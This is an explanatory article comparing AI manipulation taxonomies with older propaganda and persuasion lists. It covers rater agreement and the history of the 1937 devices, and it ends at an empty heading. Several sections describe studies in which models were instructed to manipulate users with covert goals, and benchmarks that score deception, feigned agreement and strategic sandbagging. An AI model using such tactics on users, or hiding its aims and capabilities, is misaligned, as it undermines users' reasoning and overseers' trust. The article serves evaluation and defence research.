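# Propaganda devices and influence principles as sources of AI manipulation lists

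## What is a manipulation inventory, and what is it used for?

A manipulation inventory is a list of ways to influence people, each with a name and a definition. Typical entries are flattery, appeals to fear and false urgency. Propaganda analysts, social psychologists, logicians and consumer lawyers drew up such lists with human persuaders in mind, and many of the entries are much older than chatbots. AI researchers, companies and regulators now use similar lists to set out what a chatbot must not do to its users, and to check whether it does.

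The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a short inventory of ten things Irving might try when he wants Tonya to do X and honest reasons have failed. He might make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Some of these tactics have everyday names, such as guilt trip, peer pressure and gaslighting. Not all ten are clearly manipulation, since making Tonya feel guilty may be fair if she is planning something seriously immoral.

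### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide influence, their broadest term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action but leaves the person able, at least in theory, to resist.

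Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without deception, for example by playing on someone's emotions.

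The two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Lists of techniques are partly a way to avoid this problem. A rater who can't decide whether a whole conversation was manipulative may still be able to say whether it contained an appeal to guilt.

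Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. They have described it as hidden influence, as trickery and as pressure, and some doubt that any single definition will work. The definition determines what belongs on a list. If manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips don't count, because the target usually knows what is going on. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises this objection to tying the legal definition too closely to covertness.

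Intent causes a separate problem when the persuader is a machine. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, count a system as intending an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, but they add that nobody agrees on how to establish this. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out and define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Their leading case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that. The working definition in El-Sayed and colleagues requires only that an output be likely to persuade by the wrong means, with or without intent or concealment. That seems the practical choice for testing,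 since outputs are easier to examine than motives.

### What a list can hold

Entries that look alike on the page can be quite different sorts of thing.

| Kind of item | What it names | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence principle | A general tendency to agree, neutral in itself | People say yes more readily to someone they like |
| Technique | Something a reader can point to in a message | "Your friends will think less of you if you vote for this" |
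| Mechanism | A process, or a group of system features, that explains why influence works | Trust, meaning a willingness to depend on the speaker |
| Cognitive bias | A systematic departure of judgement from good reasoning | Anchoring: the first figure someone hears pulls their own estimate towards it |
| System feature | Something the AI product is able to do | Retaining what the user said earlier |

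The map in El-Sayed and colleagues mixes most of these. It lists anchoring, gaslighting, politeness and the retention of user information as "model features", which it groups under six "mechanisms". The meaning of "mechanism" also changes, from a psychological process early in the paper to a set of model functions later.

That is harmless in a survey of what might go wrong, but it makes the entries hard to apply to a transcript. A rater can mark a threat in the text, but anchoring happens in the reader's mind, and almost any reply that mentions a number could cause it. Memory is a product feature that may leave no trace in a single reply.

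### Five jobs for one list

The loosest use of a manipulation inventory is to map risks. El-Sayed and colleagues built their map from a literature review and workshops with academics in fields including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They kept only items with a clear link to persuasion in existing research, and they say an exhaustive list is infeasible. They then ranked the groups of items by risk of harm, with deception highest and personalisation lowest. Personalisation ranked lowest because fitting an honest argument to a particular person does not damage that person's reasoning. Developers can use such a map to decide where to look for risks, and red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can use it to choose which behaviours to try to provoke.

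An inventory must be more exact when it is used to instruct a rater. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) consulted outside experts, then took eight items from the 2024 map and defined each one as a list of "manipulative cues". An LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output, then marked which cues each reply contained. In *CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), a judge instead scores each four-turn dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. The study covers 13 models and 1,000 scenarios, with a second model playing the user.

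Developers can also use the labels as training data. They can collect replies that raters have marked as fearmongering or gaslighting and train a classifier to detect similar replies. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work on text-safety classifiers that got strong results from as few as 80 labelled examples.

Company policies and laws use broader wording. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment not to allow their use for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The European Union's AI Act bans certain systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort behaviour, or does so, and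 is also significantly harmful, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

These uses have conflicting requirements. A risk map should be broad, and overlap between two entries does little harm. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that adapting to a user's views and adapting to a user's mood may not always be separable. But two raters given both entries may label the same sentence differently, even if neither has misread it.

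Rare items cause a different problem. In CogManip, two of the 15 strategies, flat denial of facts and doubling down, never appeared in 13,000 dialogues. They still belong on a risk map because another model might use them. But the dialogues contain no examples of either strategy for training a classifier or testing whether the judge would recognise it.

The evidence needed to apply a list also depends on what the list is used for. The CogManip judges read the model's written-out reasoning as well as its replies, which helps them score strategies such as pretending to concede while pursuing a hidden goal. A moderator who sees only the replies would struggle to identify that strategy. A regulator applying the AI Act needs evidence about behaviour and harm, which labelling cannot provide. Even a definition written for raters can require outside knowledge. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal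 to fear as one that exaggerates real dangers or fabricates new ones, so the rater has to know how large the danger really is.

### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, the share of a model's responses that contain manipulative cues, from efficacy, how far people's beliefs or actions change after the conversation. Counting cues measures only propensity. Propensity corresponds to process harm, the damage an attempt does to someone's reasoning whether or not it works, and efficacy corresponds to outcome harm, the harm that follows if the attempt works.

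Their experiments assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to one of three groups. The first group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a covert goal and told to use manipulative cues. The second talked to the same model with a covert goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive and didn't tell it to use manipulative cues. The third read one-sided information cards. On public policy topics, 30.3% of the model's replies to the first group contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of its replies to the second.

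Efficacy differed much less between the two AI conditions. Among people who initially opposed the position they were being pushed towards, the odds of switching sides were 2.10 times those of the card readers when the model was instructed to manipulate and 1.83 times without those instructions, a difference that was not statistically significant. So more than tripling the rate of cues had little or no detectable effect on efficacy. The efficacy figure also includes people persuaded by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. A system that produces few cues may therefore still change its users' opinions, and even a large change doesn't prove that it manipulated them.

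### Do two raters see the same thing?

A count of cues is useful only if different raters, given the same definitions, would produce roughly the same count. The percentage of messages on which raters agree includes some agreement by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for.

Suppose two raters label 100 messages for appeals to guilt. Both say yes on 20 and both say no on 60. They split on the other 20, with each rater alone in saying yes on 10 of them. Observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Each rater said yes 30 times and no 70 times. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said yes with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and both no with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

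kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The 80% agreement here corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how AI models reply to users who disagree with them. On one of its main labels, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 between an LLM judge and a human expert, and 0.54 between two human experts. Since the experts agreed with each other hardly more than the judge agreed with an expert, the categories need work, and replacing the judge with a stronger model probably won't help much.

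Kappa can also mislead when nearly every message gets the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, a human coder and an LLM judge agreed on 89.5% of 19 cases about one feature, yet kappa was 0. The human had marked the feature present in all 19 cases and the judge in 17, so the agreement expected by chance was also 17 out of 19, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. The judge may have been accurate, but the sample had no negative cases to test it on. The reverse is more likely with manipulation, because most replies are innocent. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue, a judge that always answered no would be useless but still right 91.2% of the time.

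Manipulation looks harder to label than most things. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score to six of them (35.3%). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can give credit for near misses, was 0.61, so the raters' scores were often close when they differed.

Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a challenge set of borderline ones. On a small sample of the borderline cases, alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something more stable than lay opinion. They may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 is weak support. However, they chose the challenge set for its difficulty and left out obvious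 negatives, which lowers such scores. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain, though either figure on its own is less reliable.

### A persuader that talks back

All these uses assume that influence comes in separate pieces that a reader can find and name. This is reasonable for a poster or a speech, where everyone gets the same words. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after each answer and, over a long exchange, move someone in steps too small to notice. Burtell and Woodside report that sessions with Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed at Microsoft, averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Each turn might pass a check against every entry on a list while the conversation as a whole changes someone's mind by means they would object to. But the older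 lists might still cover most of what matters, because the one being persuaded is still human. How well lists made for human persuaders apply to chatbots depends on where their entries came from and how well those entries have held up.

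## What do the lists written for AI contain, and which sources do they draw on?

The best-documented AI list is the map of persuasion published in 2024 by El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Its appendix cites sources for each entry. The eight cues in the 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues derive from this map. That study's experiments supplied the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's document describing that model, but only the study reported the counts of cues.

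### The 2024 map in full

The map has 37 model features in six groups, each with a rank for its risk of harm.

| Mechanism | Model features | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable responses whatever the context; realistic synthetic content without a label; misrepresentation of identity; fake expertise or false authority | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure; stimulation of negative emotions, including fearmongering; gaslighting; alienation or othering; scapegoating; threats; unsubstantiated guarantees and illusions of reward | Higher |
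| Anthropomorphism | Self-referential cues, such as "I"; identity cues, such as a human name; simulated emotion; prosody; human-like appearance; gaze; facial expression; social touch; gesture | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; shared interests or similarity; mimicry; praise and flattery; sycophancy and agreeableness; statements about a relationship with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring; default rule; decoy effect; reference-point framing; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
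| Personalisation | Retaining information about the user; using personally identifiable information; adapting to preferences, to views, to sentiment and to psychometric profile | Lower |

Othering divides people into "us" and "them" and attributes the bad qualities to "them". A decoy is a third option that makes one of the other two look better. Reference-point framing presents an outcome as a gain or a loss. The paper is limited to text-based AI, but six of the features it lists don't apply to text. Prosody, the tone and rhythm of speech, requires a voice, and appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture require a body or an avatar. A text chatbot could show the other 31.

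The ranking reflects how likely each group is to damage someone's reasoning, regardless of the topic or the outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues put deception at the top because they think it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. The intermediate groups can also serve honest persuasion. For example, people listen more readily to good arguments from someone they trust, and an avatar can give accurate facts about greener ways to travel. Every answer also has to arrange its information somehow, which can be done without hiding what matters most.

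The researchers call this ordering "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it. One weakness is that it ranks whole groups. Politeness and sycophancy share a rank, although a polite answer can be accurate, while a sycophantic one agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. Cherry-picking ranks one level below deception, although carefully selected true facts can mislead as badly as a lie.

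### Who gets the credit

Two lists can share an item without either having copied the other, since people noticed flattery and threats long before anyone studied them. A borrowing is documented when the authors cite the older work for that particular item. Without that citation, the items only resemble each other, even if their names match. A citation shows which work the authors chose as support, but they may have first met the idea somewhere else.

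Judging by its citations, the 2024 map draws less than one might expect on Robert Cialdini, the social psychologist whose principles of influence include liking, authority, scarcity and social proof (the tendency to do what others are doing). El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2004 magazine article by Cialdini for the claims that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like and that similarity speeds up trust. The map also includes conformity pressure and false authority, which resemble social proof and authority, but it cites other sources for them.

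Conformity pressure comes from *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 AI safety paper whose lead author, Zachary Kenton, also worked on the map. That paper discusses peer pressure, which the map's team adapted because an AI system can't belong to anyone's peer group. For false authority, the team cites a social media post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about chatbots that spout nonsense in an authoritative tone, and a 2022 language-processing paper on the misuse of rhetorical appeals.

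The influence of behavioural economics and the psychology of judgement is much clearer. The entry on reference-point framing cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, according to which people prefer a sure gain to a risky one but a risky loss to a sure one. The entry on defaults cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the one on anchoring cites a literature review, and the one on decoys cites a 1995 study of choices in travel and tourism. Cherry-picking is the exception in this group, because its main source is a 2022 paper about an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

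Cherry-picking also resembles card stacking, which means selecting the facts that favour one side. Card stacking is one of seven propaganda devices that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis named in 1937. Another, name-calling, resembles othering and scapegoating. But the map cites scholars of education and discourse for othering, social psychologists for scapegoating, and mainly the sociologist Barry Glassner for fearmongering. Its reference list includes no propaganda analysts of the 1930s and none of the schemes that language-processing researchers have built for labelling propaganda techniques. The only entry with "propaganda" in its title is a 2015 chapter from a book on models of strategic reasoning, which the researchers cite for promises of reward.

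The propaganda analysts may still have influenced the map indirectly. The reference list includes two language-processing papers on persuasion, the one on rhetorical appeals and another on persuading people to give to charity, and older material could have reached the map through either. But its authors recorded no such influence.

Much of the rest comes from research on how people respond to computers and robots. Most of the anthropomorphism group and a good part of the trust and rapport group come from this research. Flattery, in the trust and rapport group, comes from a 1997 study of computers that praise their users.

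El-Sayed and colleagues say they kept only items with clear links to persuasion, but many of the studies they cite measured other effects. In these studies, mimicry made people enjoy an interaction more, and a robot's touch reduced physiological stress and increased feelings of intimacy. These effects may well make persuasion easier, but the evidence for that is thinner. Their reference list also includes a 2009 study of flattering computers titled "I like you, but I won't listen to you". For similarity, they "hypothesise" that a model pretending to share a user's interests would build trust faster.

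### From 37 features to eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight cues with help from university professors who study manipulation, persuasion and influence. They kept the cues that the professors considered most important for tracking threats to deliberative autonomy, a person's ability to think a decision through. The eight cues do not exactly match the 2024 map, which is supposed to be their source.

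| Cue in 2026 | What it involves | Nearest feature in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted wrongly, or would do so by not acting | Stimulation of negative emotions |
| Appeals to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | Fearmongering, within the same feature |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities, or blaming a person or group unfairly | Othering and scapegoating |
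| Doubt in environment | Weakening the user's confidence in information from other people or institutions | Gaslighting, loosely |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Questioning the user's perspective, capabilities or memory | Gaslighting |
| False promises | Holding out a reward that is highly unlikely to arrive and that the speaker cannot guarantee | Unsubstantiated guarantees and illusions of reward |
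| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society | The same |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or creating a sense of scarcity | None |

Seven of the eight cues come from one group, manipulative strategies, and threats are the only item in that group with no corresponding cue. The cues no longer include flattery, sycophancy, anchoring or cherry-picking. Deception ranked highest in 2024, but most of it is now missing too. The cues still cover false promises, but a chatbot could claim to be human, or invent a reassuring statistic, without meeting any of the eight definitions.

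This narrowing may be partly practical, because an appeal to guilt is easier to spot in a single message than personalisation or an invented statistic. But a model could flatter its users in every reply and still score zero.

False urgency or scarcity has no counterpart among the 37 features. The experts may have suggested it, but Akbulut and colleagues cite no separate source for it. It closely resembles Cialdini's principle of scarcity and the bogus limited-time offers that consumer law forbids.

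Its name includes the word "false", but its definition covers any pressure that stresses a limited timeframe. A model that urges a user to act before a real tax deadline could qualify. Doubt in environment has a similar flaw. It covers raising questions about the validity of information from the media, which includes correctly telling someone that a news report is wrong. The definition of appeals to fear, however, requires exaggeration or invention. A judge who followed the definitions exactly would therefore penalise honest statements under some headings but not others.

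### PUPPET and the classic names

The 17 tactics in PUPPET, the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, sound much more like the classic lists of human persuasion. One group works on the emotions through fear, guilt, escalating shame, flattery, anger, hope and pity. Another uses social norms: authority, the bandwagon, the threat of losing status among one's peers, in-group loyalty or "flag-waving", and "prestige transfer", which associates an option with admired people. A third works on attention and mental processing through defaults, gain and loss framing, scarcity and foot-in-the-door offers. The remaining tactic is gaslighting.

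The paper credits its overall framework to the philosopher Robert Noggle and to work on information ethics by Daniel Susser and colleagues. It takes three dimensions of manipulation from them: how hidden the influence is, how far it exploits vulnerabilities, and how closely it targets the individual. The tactics are specific ways of exploiting vulnerabilities, and the paper cites no separate source for any of them.

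Yet bandwagon and transfer are two of the seven propaganda devices of 1937, and liking, authority and scarcity are among Cialdini's principles. The paper cites neither Cialdini nor the propaganda analysts. It does cite *Nudge*, the book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that popularised defaults as a policy tool, but as general background on how context shapes decisions. It also cites, as related work, a 2024 competition in detecting persuasion techniques in memes. The propaganda names could plausibly have come through that competition, though the paper doesn't say so.

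Some of PUPPET's tactics are broader than their counterparts in other lists. The 2024 map lists false authority, whereas PUPPET's example of authority is a claim that leading Harvard researchers have found an approach most effective, which would be useful evidence if true. Its example of gaslighting is "Are you sure that's really what you want?", which a good adviser might also ask. The framework partly allows for this because it has separate questions about whether the influence is hidden and whether it benefits the user, but a checklist of the 17 tactics alone would leave those questions out.

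The tactics are also hard to tell apart. Two trained annotators chose the same label for 55.1% of 98 conversational turns (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.47). The difficulty here may arise partly because the researchers gave the list to the chatbot as instructions, drawing three tactics at random for the manipulative versions, so a single turn could easily mix several.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) turned the same 17 tactics into warnings for users. Its interface tags a chatbot's message as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users can open the tag to see the specific tactic and the words that triggered it. In interviews with 12 volunteers, the researchers found that the three broad categories were easy to understand, but a side panel listing every tactic detected so far overwhelmed people, so they dropped the panel.

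In the experiment that followed, with 488 participants, people who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal than people who didn't. The interface showed the hidden goal as well as the tactics, so the list of tactics may account for only part of the effect.

### Lists that start from AI or from design

CogManip, the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, has 15 strategies in three categories:

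- **Cognitive and information manipulation:** fabrication, faking authority, doubling down, fact denial, obfuscation and perspectival subversion.
- **Affective and psychological manipulation:** two forms of sycophancy, false urgency, dependency and emotional blackmail.
- **Strategic and meta-mechanism manipulation:** bluffing, feint and bait, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging.

The third category has no real equivalent in the 2024 map. It covers cases where a model hides its objective, pretends to agree or pretends to be weak so that the user lowers their guard.

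Yue and colleagues cite psychologists when they define manipulation but draw mainly on AI research for the strategies. Bluffing and feint-and-bait come from the same Meta paper on Diplomacy that the 2024 map cites for cherry-picking. For sycophancy, they cite work on whether language models sacrifice accuracy to match a user's beliefs, and for concealed intentions, work on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. False urgency and faked authority again resemble Cialdini's scarcity and authority, though the benchmark lists the dishonest version of each.

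Obfuscation and perspectival subversion come from an earlier gaslighting benchmark, as does the description of fact denial and doubling down as "first-degree gaslighting", the open kind. So four of the 15 strategies are forms of gaslighting, while the 2024 map has one such feature and Akbulut and colleagues have at most two such cues. Yue and colleagues add up the 15 strategy ratings to get a model's total, so a model that obscures and reframes can score under two strategies for behaviour that another list would count once. Differences between models' totals may therefore depend partly on how finely the researchers divided gaslighting.

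DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, starts from dark patterns, the interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a test of single replies for patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and user retention. Retention is a useful addition to the other lists because a chatbot can try to keep someone talking without arguing for anything, and a list of ways to win agreement could miss that.

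### Old relatives of new items

The table matches items from these lists with their closest older counterparts. "2024 map" refers to the map by El-Sayed and colleagues, and "2026 cues" refers to the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues list.

| AI item | Older relative | Source the AI researchers give | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity (2024 map) | Cialdini's principle of liking | Cialdini's 2004 article | Documented |
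| Anchoring, defaults, decoys, reference-point framing (2024 map) | Behavioural economics and research on cognitive biases | Works from those fields | Documented |
| Sneaking (DarkBench) | Dark patterns in websites and apps | Dark patterns, named in the benchmark's title | Documented for the list as a whole |
| Flattery (2024 map, PUPPET) | Cialdini's principle of liking | Experiments with computers that flatter; none in PUPPET | Resemblance |
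| Conformity pressure (2024 map, 2026 cues) | Bandwagon device of 1937; Cialdini's social proof | An AI safety paper on peer pressure | Resemblance |
| Bandwagon, prestige transfer (PUPPET) | Bandwagon and transfer devices of 1937 | None for the items | Resemblance, with shared names |
| Othering, scapegoating (2024 map) | Name-calling device of 1937 | Research on discourse, education and social psychology | Resemblance |
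| Cherry-picking (2024 map) | Card-stacking device of 1937 | Chiefly a paper on an AI that plays Diplomacy | Resemblance |
| False or faked authority (2024 map, CogManip) | Testimonial device of 1937; Cialdini's authority | Recent work on AI and language processing | Resemblance |
| False urgency or scarcity (2026 cues) | Cialdini's scarcity; bans on bogus limited-time offers | The 2024 map, which has no such item | Resemblance |
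| Threats and promises of reward (2024 map) | Threat and promise in studies of compliance gaining | An AI safety paper; work on temptation and strategic reasoning | Resemblance |
| Foot-in-the-door (PUPPET) | The compliance technique of the same name | None for the item | Resemblance, with a changed meaning |

The lists written for AI mostly cite behavioural economics, research on computers and other AI papers. They draw on older persuasion and propaganda research mainly by borrowing its names and ideas, often without citing it. When an item has no citation, readers aren't directed to the experiments that tested it or the criticism it received.

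*The Hidden Puppet Master* defines foot-in-the-door differently from social psychology. In social psychology, the persuader gets someone to agree to a small request and then makes a larger one. The paper defines the tactic as making a small commitment look reasonable beside an extreme one. In its example, the chatbot says that the full programme is a big commitment and suggests the free trial. This is closer to door-in-the-face, in which the persuader makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. A classifier trained on this example would learn to flag offers of free trials and could miss a chatbot that builds up from one small agreement to the next.

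## Where did the seven propaganda devices of 1937 come from, and why did scholars drop them?

PUPPET uses the names bandwagon and transfer without giving a source, but both were on a list that Clyde Miller drew up for his classes in New York in the 1930s. Miller was a former newspaper reporter who handled publicity for Columbia University and taught at its Teachers College. Schiffrin describes a personal reason for his interest in propaganda in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (2022). In 1918 he covered a speech against the First World War by the socialist leader Eugene Debs, told the federal prosecutor that Debs had broken the Espionage Act, and testified at the trial. Debs got ten years in prison. After six months in wartime France, Miller decided that Debs had been right and that he himself had been fooled by propaganda.

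### From lecture notes to a national list

Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traced the list through Miller's drafts. One version, which Miller probably finished in autumn 1936 for a school administrators' yearbook, had six devices. It left out plain folks and called transfer "flag waving". At about the same time, Miller and an assistant, Violet Edwards, published all seven in a guide to that year's presidential campaign, also calling transfer "flag waving". PUPPET now lists flag-waving and prestige transfer as separate tactics.

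In 1937 Edward Filene, a department-store owner who feared for American democracy, gave Miller $10,000 to start the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. The seven devices were published that November in the Institute's *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), an unsigned article in the second issue of its monthly bulletin. In Sproule's view, Miller had a bulletin to fill and adapted his lecture notes, and Sproule's evidence does not indicate that he based the list on a systematic survey of propaganda.

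The list was an immediate success. Newspapers, ministers and teachers asked to reprint it, and within a few years an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's methods. Students at a Bronx high school put on a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

The sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee then applied the list to a single persuader in *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (Lee and Lee, 1939). They analysed the radio talks of Father Charles Coughlin, a Detroit priest whose antisemitic broadcasts had an estimated 30 million listeners. The Institute marked up speeches phrase by phrase with small symbols, roughly the way people later labelled text for language software. Extracts in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (1995) show a thumb turned down for name calling, an old shoe for plain folks and an ace of spades for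 card stacking. The book on Coughlin sold about 30,000 copies, and its success left Miller with less of the credit for his own list.

### The seven devices

The examples below come from the 1937 article.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example from the 1930s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name calling | Attaches a bad label to an idea or person so that people reject it without looking at the evidence | "Roosevelt is a red. Defeat his program." |
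| Glittering generalities | Attaches a "virtue word" so that people approve without looking at the evidence | Selling a labour programme as "social justice" or "the right to work" |
| Transfer | Carries over the prestige of something people revere, often through a symbol | A cartoon in which Uncle Sam disapproves of spending on unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Has a respected or hated person or group speak for or against something | A smoker who says that a Camel cigarette gives "the grandest 'lift'" |
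| Plain folks | Wins confidence by appearing to be just like the audience | A candidate who raids the kitchen cupboard for apple pie in front of reporters |
| Card stacking | Distorts, omits or invents facts to favour one side | A publicity "build-up" that turns a mediocre candidate into an intellectual giant |
| Band wagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win." |

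Some of the definitions are loose. The 1937 entry on testimonials is nearly circular, since it says the propagandist "makes use of testimonials". Miller defined card stacking as the use of "all the arts of deception", including lies and censorship. The Lees later broadened it to any selection of facts or falsehoods that gives the best or worst possible case. Their definition covers even a defence lawyer who tells the truth but leaves out facts that hurt the client.

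### Recognising the trick and judging the cause

Miller opened the article by claiming that propaganda fools people "chiefly because we don't recognize it". The devices stir up emotion, which leads people to overlook the evidence. Someone who can name the device can set it aside and ask whether the idea has any merit. Lee and Lee called knowledge of the devices the most important step towards freeing one's mind from propagandists, though not the only one.

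Knowing a device's name doesn't give readers the facts they need to expose a lie. Miller himself called card stacking the hardest device to detect, partly because readers may lack those facts.

Identifying a device was also not meant to settle whether the propaganda was bad. In its opening announcement, reprinted in its first annual volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) defined propaganda neutrally, as any opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. That definition would include a vaccination campaign. The Institute judged propaganda good or bad by whether it preserved or undermined democracy, which it divided into political, economic, social and religious freedoms.

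The Lees applied this distinction to the devices themselves. They considered a testimonial fair if it emphasized an accurate idea, and unfair if the source was untrustworthy or the propagandist distorted or invented the source's words. Yet Miller also wrote that intelligent citizens don't want anyone to work on their emotions without their knowledge, even for a good cause. He objected to the method regardless of the result, much as Akbulut and colleagues now distinguish process harm from outcome harm.

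### The case against the list

Complaints began almost at once. In autumn 1937, the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays called the Institute's approach "superficial and unscientific." Robert Lynd, a sociologist on the Institute's board, passed on a student's remark that the article read like a high-school freshman's summary of Harold Lasswell, a leading scholar of propaganda. Lasswell was then developing quantitative content analysis, which counts how often each kind of content appears in a body of text.

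Sproule points out that Miller's devices were useless for such counts because they overlap. Miller gives "We believe the John Lewis plan of labor organization is splendid" as an example of a testimonial, but the "we" also invites others to join a crowd, and "splendid" is arguably a virtue word, so a coder could defend three different labels. The Lees described glittering generalities as name calling in reverse, and wrote that the band wagon works with the help of all the other devices. This is a valid criticism of the list as a measuring tool, but the overlap matters much less to a newspaper reader, who only needs to notice that something is off.

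Social theorists found the list too thin. Miller gave each device a paragraph or so, and Sproule judges that the Institute never improved much on that. The Lees added questions for readers to ask about each device, such as what a virtue word really means, but neither version explains why a device works on some people and not others, or how much difference it makes. Leonard Doob, a psychologist on the board, later said he would not have dreamed of using the seven devices in a scholarly work after the war.

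A more serious objection is that learning the devices may not protect anyone. Osborn (1939) reported a doctoral study at the State University of Iowa in *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* and concluded that people could score high on knowledge and intelligence and still be "highly susceptible to propaganda influences" (quoted in *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking*, 2016). The National Council for the Social Studies had devoted its 1937 yearbook to teaching students about propaganda techniques. In its 1942 yearbook, two contributors cited Osborn and judged that approach too narrow because it had not made students less susceptible.

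Sproule also cites later work, including experiments by Rex Collier in 1944 and by Roy Wood and colleagues in 1970, to support the conclusion that the devices did not reliably prevent attitude change. Collier measured people's attitudes after they had critically examined the propaganda, which is close to what the Institute asked its readers to do.

These findings count against Miller's premise, though they leave room for a small or occasional benefit. A lesson in advance also differs from a warning beside the message, like the one Smith and colleagues gave chatbot users in 2026. The Institute had little evidence to counter these findings. It had tried out its study materials in more than 400 schools and colleges, and the Lees reported that the devices were "workable" and that anyone could use them. This is evidence that students could apply the labels, but it doesn't show whether the labels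 made them harder to fool.

In 1941 the newspaper columnist Max Lerner complained that the Institute was turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. He argued that the resulting "universal skepticism" helped Hitler by leaving the public unable to decide. Board members also worried about cynicism, and the Institute added exercises in which students traced the influences on their own opinions.

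Lerner offered no measurements, and he wanted the public to accept one particular message. But the list does make this mistake easy. Miller's examples of "bad names" include "fascist" and "dictator". Strictly, a label is name calling only when it takes the place of evidence, so calling Hitler a dictator was fair. A student who had learned to spot bad names quickly could still have marked it as a trick. The Institute meant its separate test of good and bad to correct for this, but the test took more thought than the labels and never became as famous.

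In 1942 the sociologist William Garber objected to the whole method of taking statements apart, writing that understanding "does not necessarily follow the breaking-down of a statement" and the calm study of its pieces. His objection applies well to the phrase-by-phrase symbols, which leave out who paid for a campaign and what they stood to gain. The Institute had partly conceded the point by then. In 1938 its president, the psychologist Hadley Cantril, complained that the bulletin was wearing the devices "to a frazzle", and by early 1939 the bulletin had mostly replaced the labels with reporting on particular campaigns and the motives behind them.

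### Did the Institute use its own devices?

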